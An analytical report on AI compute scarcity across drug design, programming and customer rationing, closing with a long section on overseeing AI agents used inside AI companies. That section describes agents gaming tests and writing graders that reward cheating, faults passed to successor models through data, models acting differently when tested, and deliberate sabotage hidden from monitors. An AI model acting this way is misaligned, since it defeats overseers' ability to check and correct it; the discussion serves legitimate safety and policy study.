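Governments provide compute too. The US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research, with biotechnology among its priorities. Britain's public Isambard-AI computer has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. In a year they could supply about 48 million chip-hours, enough for 19,000 design sessions like Anthropic's. At 30 designs per session, that would give laboratories 570,000 proteins to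 test. Isambard-AI serves many other fields, but even a tenth of its time could produce about ten times as many designs as the roughly 5,700 in the two largest public collections.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to go first

An AI company that develops its own drugs waits a long time for its return. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar that arrives 13 years from now is worth about 29 cents today. Much of the benefit also goes to patients and to other companies that learn from the results. If laboratories are already busy testing earlier designs, another chip adds little to biology and could do more elsewhere.

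An AI company that sells tokens to drugmakers is paid immediately, while the drugmaker waits for the drug to pay off. Drugmakers can also afford to outbid many other customers. If chip rents tripled, a $10,000 design session would cost $30,000, still very little next to the hundreds of millions a Phase 3 trial costs. A shortage would be much harder on a university laboratory with a fixed grant.

High drug prices don't necessarily direct compute to the diseases that do the most harm. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. Regulators more often accept early measurements for blood cancers, so trials are shorter and companies can sell the drug for longer before its patent expires. If AI makes discovery cheap but trials stay slow, investment may shift further towards diseases with short trials.

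Philanthropy and company missions can correct some of this. Biohub builds protein models with its founders' money, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic chose diseases drug companies consider unprofitable. Anthropic also expects this work to help it build better models and tools, so its motives are partly commercial.

### Limits on access

Even with unlimited chips, many biologists could not use the strongest models for their work. Research that helps with a vaccine can also help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic reduced these transfers by about 85%, but the filter still redirected professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The news site DIGIT reports that a government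 order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all users earlier that summer.

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only to organisations it approves. It began with American customers and expanded to the rest of the world in September. Under OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, and their research must fit their institution's mission. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause some legitimate researchers a lot of difficulty.

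Low use of frontier models in biology is weak evidence of a compute shortage, because access rules can also limit use. Anthropic offered biologists free subscriptions while it kept them from using its best models for professional research, and it still needs chips to answer the questions it sends to a weaker model. It has since opened a programme that gives verified life scientists its Mythos models with looser safeguards, and their usage would be better evidence. If it rises quickly at unchanged prices, the old rules were probably holding it back. If approved scientists soon run into usage limits, compute is probably scarce too.

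Restrictions apply mostly to general models. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of other biological models. A biologist who can't use Claude or GPT-Rosalind for protein design can still run many specialised models on rented chips, but has to coordinate them by hand, which often takes weeks.

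## Ordinary software and the rationing of paying customers

A company can use software the same week an agent writes it, while a drug that an agent helped design still needs years of trials. This is one reason programming takes so much of the compute that AI companies sell.

### What customers use the models for

The available figures on programming range from 4% to about half of all use, mostly because they count different things.

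| Source | Period | What it counts | Programming share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | 2025 | Messages | 4.2% |
| Anthropic, chat and Cowork | Spring 2026 | Conversations, sorted by what Claude produced | About 17% |
| Anthropic, Claude.ai | February 2026 | Conversations, sorted by task | 35% |
| OpenRouter, models from many companies | November 2025 | Tokens | About 50% |

The lowest figure comes from OpenAI research reported by Gizmodo. That figure is old, and most of OpenAI's programming customers work outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that it "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases".

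The 35% comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that code and technical work made up about a sixth of conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, its agent for office work, slightly less than explanations did. This doesn't show that programming halved in a few months, because the June report sorted conversations by what Claude produced, so a question about how a piece of code works could count as an explanation. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) also describes coding tasks shifting from chat to automated work through the API, the service that lets other programs use Claude directly.

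For a company short of chips, tokens are a better measure than conversations. Building an app in chat or Cowork takes more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many. If 17 of every 100 conversations are about code and use three times the median, and the other 83 use the median, programming takes 38% of the tokens. Coding agents also tend to run on larger models, which need more compute per token. Opus, the largest model in Anthropic's comparison, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations.

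The highest estimate of programming's share comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. A chart in OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025) shows programming rising from 11% of tokens in May 2025 to around 50% in November. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so the share for all AI use is probably lower. The figure also doesn't show how much customers spent. In October 2026, the most-used model on the service over thirty days, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, processed 123 trillion tokens, compared with 23 trillion for Claude Opus 5.5. An Opus token costs far more, so Anthropic could easily have earned more from fewer tokens. OpenRouter cautions that its rankings measure neither users nor spending.

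None of these sources gives the share of revenue or chip-hours that goes to programming. A rough comparison suggests that a small group of programmers could need as much compute as everyone else. About 4 million developers a week were using Codex in spring 2026. By August, ChatGPT had more than a billion users, or at least 250 for every Codex user. If each Codex user consumed a million output tokens a day, as Meta's employees do on average, together they would use as many tokens as a billion people using 4,000 a day each.

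### One rewrite and what it cost

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has published the cost of rewriting its Copilot runtime, the program that runs coding agents by managing their sessions, giving them tools and sending their requests to a model. In 2026 GitHub moved the runtime from TypeScript to Rust, a faster language, and ended up with more than 800,000 lines of new code. Toub, the engineer who led the work, wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

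Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust took about 14.5 weeks and roughly $120,000 in tokens, according to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. GitHub advertised the migration as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, but the engineer's colleagues reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other programs. In GitHub's tests, the new runtime was three to six times as fast as the old one in its standard setup.

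The tokens cost about 15 cents per line. At the $400,000 salary assumed earlier for an AI researcher, Toub's time would have cost about $110,000, nearly as much as the tokens. The job would once have taken a team a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). Five engineers on the same salary would have cost $3 million over eighteen months. Even if token prices tripled, GitHub would still save most of that $3 million, so it could outbid many other customers, much as drugmakers can.

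The rewrite needed little hardware. If GitHub's bill was at list prices, and $2.90 of revenue again corresponds to a dollar of compute, the tokens took about $41,000 of compute. At $3 per chip-hour, that is roughly six H100s running continuously for the whole period. Programming takes so much compute because companies have many jobs like this, including ones they would not have attempted before. Engineer's Codex lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies now rewriting large parts of their software, which engineers treated for decades as a classic mistake. Anthropic estimates that moving a million lines to a new language used to cost $3 million to $4 million over four years, and now costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

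Automated tests make it possible to accept this much code. When a program replaces an older one, engineers can run both on the same tests and look for differences. GitHub merged the new runtime in 128 batches and kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The batches averaged more than 6,000 lines, and no human read all of the code.

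Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had an even better check because its tests were written in TypeScript and worked equally well on the old version, written in Zig, and the new one, written in Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how 64 copies of Claude rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days. Each change went through two further reviews before an agent saved it. Nothing compiled at first, and Claude needed another 12 hours or so to fix about 1,600 errors. Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000.

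The Bun project also shows why agents use so many tokens. Every change went through a writer and two reviews, and agents had to read existing code before changing it. Aubakirova, Atallah and Clark (2026) analysed OpenRouter's records and found that programming requests averaged more than 20,000 tokens of input. An agent may send hundreds of such requests in one job.

But tests don't check everything, and people have limited time to review the rest. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Demand for agents may therefore grow more slowly in work that a person has to check than in programming, where tests can do more of the checking.

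### How companies ration compute

When customers want more than a company can serve, the obvious response is to raise prices. The customers who value the compute most then keep it, provided they can afford it. Suppose a company can serve 1,000 requests an hour. A bank wants 600 and would pay $5 for each, while students want 800 and would pay $1 for each. If the bank gets all it wants and students get the rest, the requests are worth $3,400 to customers. If each group gets 500, the total falls to $3,000, but the students get 100 more answers.

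AI companies have often chosen to limit customers' usage rather than raise prices. Lennart Heim, an AI compute researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, thinks they want everyone to keep some access. A company that expects more chips within months also has little reason to raise prices and drive customers to a rival.

Limits are particularly important for flat-rate subscriptions. Most internet services cost little more to provide to a heavy user than to a light one, but someone who uses an AI model ten times as much needs about ten times the compute. If a subscriber paying $20 a month uses $5 of compute, the company has $15 left for its other costs. If another uses $50, the company loses $30. Customers who pay by the token cover their own use, so companies mostly put limits on subscribers.

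Anthropic rationed paying customers in spring 2026. In late March, some of its heaviest users reported reaching a five-hour usage limit in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their allowance faster at busy hours, and it stopped some outside tools, including the agent OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that OpenAI responded by promising to double its own limits. GitHub also introduced per-session and weekly token limits for Copilot in April, as Willison describes.

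Limits at busy hours make sense because unused chip time can't be stored. Customers who run their work at night instead use compute that might otherwise sit idle. Axios reports that Anthropic also schedules training around peak hours. This reduces the conflict between customers and research but can't eliminate it when demand is high all day, particularly since Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development.

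Slower service has a similar effect. A company can let requests queue, or offer a discount to customers who will wait hours for an answer. A programmer running a long job overnight may accept the wait, but a person in a conversation probably won't.

Customers may not notice when a company gives them a smaller model. ChatGPT's Auto mode chooses which model answers each question, and Anthropic began giving Claude users the smaller Sonnet model by default. A few weeks before the March complaints, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that Anthropic had lowered a default setting for how much the model thinks. These changes save compute without reducing the number of questions a customer may ask. The customer loses nothing on a simple question but gets a worse answer to a difficult one for the same fee, which is in effect a price increase.

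Long contracts give customers some protection from rationing, because a customer that has reserved capacity for a year is harder to cut off. They also let the AI company know how many chips it will need. But many customers prefer not to commit. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company must keep paying for its chips.

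Even very large customers can run into limits. In 2026, Google capped Meta's use of its Gemini models, which Meta had been using to remove harmful content and scams from its platforms. Constantin reports that several other Google customers also faced restrictions, which makes a real lack of capacity more likely, though Google competes with Meta and could have had a commercial reason for the cap. Meta has been moving this work to its own model, Muse Spark. The cap freed some of Google's chips but may have permanently lost it some business. The shortage most directly affected Meta's users, who rely on these filters.

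### Security or capacity: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing security. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix the flaws before attackers could find them.

The announcement came only weeks after Anthropic had tightened its usage limits, so the company may also have lacked the chips to serve such a model widely. Either a chip shortage or a security risk would lead a company to limit access, but the reason should affect which customers it chooses. A company short only of chips would offer the model to whoever pays most, perhaps with strict limits, and widen access as new hardware arrives. A company worried about misuse would choose customers by identity and purpose, and keep out unknown buyers even if it had idle chips.

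Anthropic's choice of organisations fits the security explanation better. So does its later treatment of biology, where it launched the related model Claude Fable 5 with strict filters, then loosened them for verified scientists. The timing of the wider release is less useful for choosing between the explanations, because by then Anthropic had both developed its safeguards and rented many chips from SpaceX. Security concerns alone probably explain the restriction, but a chip shortage would have made it much less costly, since Anthropic could use the chips it didn't use for Mythos Preview to serve customers of other models.

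Governments can also restrict access for reasons unrelated to capacity. The Pragmatic Engineer attributes Fable's suspension in 2026 to American export controls.

### Who goes without

Free users are the most exposed to a shortage, since they bring in almost no immediate revenue. Heavy users on flat-rate plans come next because the company loses money on them, though they may value the service highly.

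Start-ups have trouble getting compute because they can't promise to buy as much as a large company can. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that firms that lease compute from cloud providers and resell it were finding it harder to get enough supply. Some have begun buying their own chips, which protects them from the next shortage, but they lose money if rental prices fall. If token prices double, academics on fixed grants can afford only half as many experiments, and they can't make up the difference by selling a product.

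People in poorer countries already use frontier models much less. A 2025 Anthropic report found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as their share of the population would predict, compared with 0.27 times for India and 0.2 times for Nigeria. Incomes, internet access and language can explain much of this gap, which predates the 2026 limits. The report also found that countries with lower use tend to devote more of it to coding. Coding tends to use more tokens per message, so limits on tokens could hurt users in these countries more than limits on messages would.

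OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that countries with low use of ChatGPT per person were gradually catching up, so the evidence doesn't show poorer countries falling further behind in overall use. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose most in the rankings between the first and second quarters of 2026. But these figures count messages, so they could improve even if wealthy customers were getting longer answers from better models.

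### Cheaper models as an answer

One reply is that people who can't get the best model won't have to wait long for something as good. Epoch AI's figures on falling costs imply that a task that cost $100 with last year's best model costs about $8 now. Customers are also willing to switch. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's use in March 2026 to more than half. Token volume nearly tripled, while OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60%.

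This is a good answer for someone whose needs don't change. A teacher who was happy with last year's model can soon get the same help for much less money. It works less well for people who compete with customers of the newest models. A small software company whose agents are a year old may lose business to one with current agents, and a defender with last year's model may miss a flaw that an attacker can find with this year's. If AI progress has roughly doubled in pace, being a year behind also means a larger gap in ability than it used to.

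Cheaper models also need chips, so companies may still be short of compute if customers respond to lower prices by using many more tokens.

### How customers' software feeds AI research

Revenue from ordinary software helps pay for AI research. Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, another billion dollars of revenue would correspond to $180 million to $290 million of research compute, depending on which earlier estimate of its research share is right. Investors can supply the money sooner, but they do so partly because they expect the revenue. Serving programmers can therefore take chips from research this month and pay for more next year.

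Companies also use the coding ability they develop for customers to do their own research. A model that is better at finding bugs in a bank's software will often be better at finding them in a training program, and Anthropic's researchers use Claude Code, which the company also sells. The skills only partly transfer, since building ordinary websites probably doesn't teach a model which experiment to run.

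AI companies need plenty of ordinary software themselves. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes how three engineers used Codex to produce about a million lines in five months, including an application, internal tools and documentation. It might be hard to tell from the code alone how much of it helped AI research. At Anthropic, agents also help employees close sales and process contracts, which supports research mainly by bringing in money.

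The rewrites described above are hard to classify. Bun now runs inside Claude Code, so a faster or more reliable Bun can help the agents that Anthropic's researchers use. GitHub's runtime is commercial software, but it is meant to run coding agents, and some of its customers build AI. If OpenAI rewrote its experiment scheduler, the agents, tests and code could look almost the same as GitHub's. The main difference would be how people used the finished program.

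## Overseeing AI systems that work inside the companies

An AI company can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings, from very low in February to low.

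*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before its public release. Governments have also concentrated on the period just before release. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, because officials wanted to understand the models' security implications before they reached the market. But if a company uses a new model for research for three months before selling it, the model may have written much of the code and training data for its successor by the time evaluators test it. A bad result could delay the sale, but the company would still have to find and check everything the model had done.

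Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model, which a test of the model alone can't reveal. Testing the final version couldn't have caught a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had predicted that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies that built them.

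### How a fault could pass to later models

A research agent can pass a fault on to later models without intending to. Suppose training has taught an agent to make tests pass by whatever means work. The company asks it to write the program that will score the next model's attempts at coding problems. The agent writes one that checks the answers but not whether the model cheated to get them. During reinforcement learning, the program rewards cheating, so the next model cheats more often, and that model then writes the scoring program for its successor.

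A model can also pass a fault to another through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write only lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers became fonder of owls too. The effect disappeared when the two were built from different base models, so it may matter more when a company keeps retraining one model than when it trains a new one from scratch.

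Whether such faults die out or build up depends on how many of them the company removes in each generation. If g is the factor by which each generation would multiply a fault without any checks, and c is the share that the checks remove, then

fault rate after n generations = fault rate today × [g × (1 − c)]ⁿ

Suppose an agent misbehaves once in 100,000 actions, and that without checks this rate would triple with each new generation (g = 3). If checks remove half of the faults in each generation, the rate rises to about one in 9,000 after six generations. If they remove three quarters, it falls to about one in 560,000. The company has to remove at least two thirds of the faults each time to keep the rate from rising. These numbers are invented, and for many faults g may be below 1, meaning they would become rarer even without checks. But a company that doubles its pace of development also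 halves the time its reviewers have for each generation.

Anthropic thinks today's rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors, until people lose control of the models. It also thinks the models could be aligned and capable enough to find safety methods that people have missed. Deliberate sabotage would be harder to catch than the faulty scoring program, because a model that set out to "poison its successor", as Apollo Research puts it, would also try to hide the evidence.

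### What the rules require

Two of the main rules and proposals are binding, and neither was written mainly for AI agents that do research.

| Rule | Binding? | What it asks about models inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Large developers must publish and follow a safety plan that covers internal use, and send the state summaries of the risks |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | Developers must assess and reduce serious risks, but purely internal models may fall outside the Act |
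| EU code of practice | No, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the Act | Signatories assess risks throughout development |
| White House accord | No | Companies set up internal controls, safety teams, outside audits and board reviews |
| SAFE AI Act | No, it is a discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send a summary of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

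Developers must also report certain incidents, including any in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The faulty scoring program described above probably wouldn't qualify, because the agent didn't deceive anyone. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Publicity and the threat of further legislation probably give companies more reason to comply than the fine does.

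Whether the European rules apply depends on whether a company puts a model on the market. The AI Act's preamble excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights aren't affected. A research agent could fall on either side, because it never talks to a customer but the company may need it to build its next product. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, identify this kind of unclear scope as one of three gaps through which internal systems could escape the oversight that the 2025 American and European rules were meant to provide. The code of practice reduces the problem for models that a company later releases, because signatories also assess risks during development. Its effect on a model like Anthropic's Model 2 is less clear.

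President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

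The companies agreed on dates only in December. By December 31, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance. But no date has been set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing a contract. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

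Congress has stronger proposals, but none has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act draft has one Republican backer. The draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and if models were replaced as quickly as GPT-5 was, a company could go through four generations in that time. An earlier federal draft from June would require large developers to publish how they decide on internal use. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, which state laws include. Outsiders are least likely to discover these incidents on their own.

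### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff. In September, Anthropic announced that it would give embedded evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as the share of AI research that Claude leads. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team began receiving this access in October. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators.

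METR's earlier reviews show why the access matters. In May, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because its argument didn't account for a possible large speed-up before AI could do all the work. METR could find that gap by reading the argument, but a reviewer who has only a company's report can't check whether the company left something out of it. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also relied entirely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions.

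Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's November study of the pace of research, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and explain which findings depended on the missing parts. Readers therefore know roughly where they have to trust METR's judgement. This is better than a veto, although they still can't check that judgement.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research has six people there for four months. They will test four claims:

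- OpenAI's training didn't reward models for subverting its controls.
- Demanding tests don't provoke such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if it has a formal statement from OpenAI or its own independent evidence. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, and the logs from that week are missing. Apollo Research couldn't report that the monitor was off without OpenAI's agreement, but it could report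 that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also compares Goodfire's role to contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The criticism of the access seems fair, because OpenAI chooses what to provide for each assessment and evaluators can't ask for records they don't know exist.

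Funding can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Paying evaluators from an independently run fund that several developers contribute to would make them less dependent on any one developer.

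### Anthropic's oversight measure and its threshold

One of the three measures that Anthropic published in September concerns its "ability to oversee and intervene in actions that AI agents take" on its systems. Covering both oversight and intervention matters because a monitor that detects a harmful action an hour later helps investigators but doesn't prevent the harm. In a hypothetical case where monitors cover 98% of agents' actions, detect 90% of the harmful ones they cover and stop 80% of those in time, they would prevent only about 71% of harmful actions. High coverage alone would therefore be a poor guide to safety. An embedded evaluator could test all three steps by having an agent attempt something forbidden but harmless.

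Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects a sufficient speed-up. In its amended share filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not because of what it had observed from current models.

The statement can be read as caution or as a way to avoid a more awkward admission. A threshold that applies in advance gives a company time to prepare. It also allowed Anthropic to accept the label without saying that its current models had doubled the pace of its research, a question on which the public and private versions of its August report differed. The statement deserves more weight than a blog post because it appears in a share filing, where the law punishes false statements, although an expectation is hard to prove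 false.

Anthropic wrote the threshold, decided when it applied and can change it. SB 53 limits this freedom somewhat by requiring large developers to follow their published safety plans and explain any material changes. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation to go further, with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

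### Models that are harder to monitor

Companies commonly use one frontier model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions and often the reasoning text in which the agent plans them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported on December 2 that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

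The evidence comes from tests before release, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents go unnoticed in a company's daily work. But a company that tests a model and then relies on the same monitor for later models should expect the monitor to miss more over time.

Some controls work equally well when an agent's reasoning is unreadable. After Claude agents gained access to live systems during testing, Anthropic blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced standing access to model weights and customer data, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. These controls offer less protection against a bad scoring program, because the agent had permission to write it.

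OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies adopt common limits on their models, based partly on how well the models predict text after the first stage of training. A company wouldn't cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports work on shared measures and writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But he points out that the text-prediction measure takes no account of reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve science problems. A research agent could therefore improve a great deal without approaching the limit. If AISI is right about the trend, the monitoring requirement could also hold companies back more than Pachocki's proposal initially suggests.

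### Compute and people for oversight

Safety work competes with research and customers for scarce chips. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team, working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. By then the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded it.

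OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounds because it was a share of a fixed amount of computing capacity. If "secured" meant capacity already running, the promise covered a fifth of at most 0.2 gigawatts, or up to 0.04 gigawatts, which would have been about 2% of OpenAI's capacity by the end of 2025. If it also included contracts for later delivery, the promise would have been larger. Either way, a company that grows several-fold a year can keep such a promise with a shrinking share of its capacity, which makes OpenAI's reported failure to do so in the first year more significant.

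The best current figure for safety research's share of compute is from Anthropic, where it received 6% of R&D compute in one week of July, half of what AI-driven research received. At the second quarter's rate of spending, that is about $130 million to $200 million a quarter, depending on how much of its compute Anthropic gave to R&D. It's hard to say whether this is enough, because safety research doesn't always need many chips. A team examining a small model may need more time and better ideas instead. A single week's figure also can't show whether safety research keeps its share when customers suddenly want more compute.

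Unlike much safety research, monitoring has to grow with the amount of work agents do. Suppose a monitor that rereads everything an agent does uses a fifth as much compute as the agent. If all of Anthropic's AI-driven research compute went to running agents, monitoring would take 2.4% of R&D compute, or 40% of the amount that went to safety work. The true figure would be lower because some of that compute went to experiments. A company short of chips can also save compute by using a smaller monitor or checking only a sample of the work. Nobody outside the company would notice a weaker monitor the way customers notice slower answers.

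People have to investigate the actions that monitors flag. If agents take a million actions a day and a monitor flags one in a thousand, the company has 1,000 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, that is 167 hours, or full-time work for about 21 people. With twice as many agents, the company would need about 42 people unless it made the monitor less sensitive. During an earlier security push, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, as eSecurity Planet reports, so they were unavailable for other projects.

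Outside evaluators are even scarcer. METR's study of Anthropic and Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI are each the work of a handful of people. More money will help, but people who can judge whether a training run rewarded the wrong behaviour can usually earn a high salary at an AI company.

### Which risks to watch first

Compute scarcity is a reason to start with oversight inside the leading companies. Their newest models run on large numbers of chips that only a few companies can afford, so a few dozen well-placed evaluators could watch much of the most advanced AI research. A fault they catch there can be fixed before it reaches later models, products and customers. Police, consumer agencies and security firms can't do this work because they don't see inside the companies.

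The argument is weaker for dangers that need little compute. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Evaluators at a few companies can detect a dangerous ability early, but they may have less than half a year before anyone with a rack of chips can use it.

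Attackers already use AI that is far from able to improve itself. In its threat report for September, Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It argues that AI is dangerous mainly because it lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage of an attack, and not just because it can write new exploits. Better oversight of research agents wouldn't have stopped these attackers, because they were customers. Catching them requires checks on accounts and traffic.

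Biological misuse could do far more harm in a single case. According to The Next Web, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build a biological weapon did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. An embedded evaluator who checked whether the filters covered all of the company's traffic could have found the gap, which suggests that oversight inside the companies can help against misuse too.

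A widely used product can harm many people even if it harms only a tiny share of its users. If a chatbot with a billion users seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them each year, 10,000 people would suffer annually. That harm would be certain and recurring, whereas loss of control over self-improving AI may never happen. But doctors, courts and journalists can notice harm to users and push the company to correct it, while a fault that one AI system inherits from another may give them no such warning.

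On present evidence, an additional evaluator would probably do the most good inside a frontier company, mainly because so few evaluators work there now. That doesn't justify taking staff from biosecurity or cyber defence, where many of the skills are different. An evaluator who covers both research agents and misuse filters would also be more useful than one who covers only research agents.

The most useful evidence would come from deliberately planting faults. A company could secretly give a research agent a harmless bad habit, such as favouring one arbitrary word, and see whether reviewers find it before it reaches the next model. If they repeatedly missed it, research oversight would deserve more people. The case for adding them would be stronger if a point on the capability index began to raise research productivity by more than the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. If reviewers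 reliably caught such faults over several generations of models, evaluators could spend more time elsewhere.

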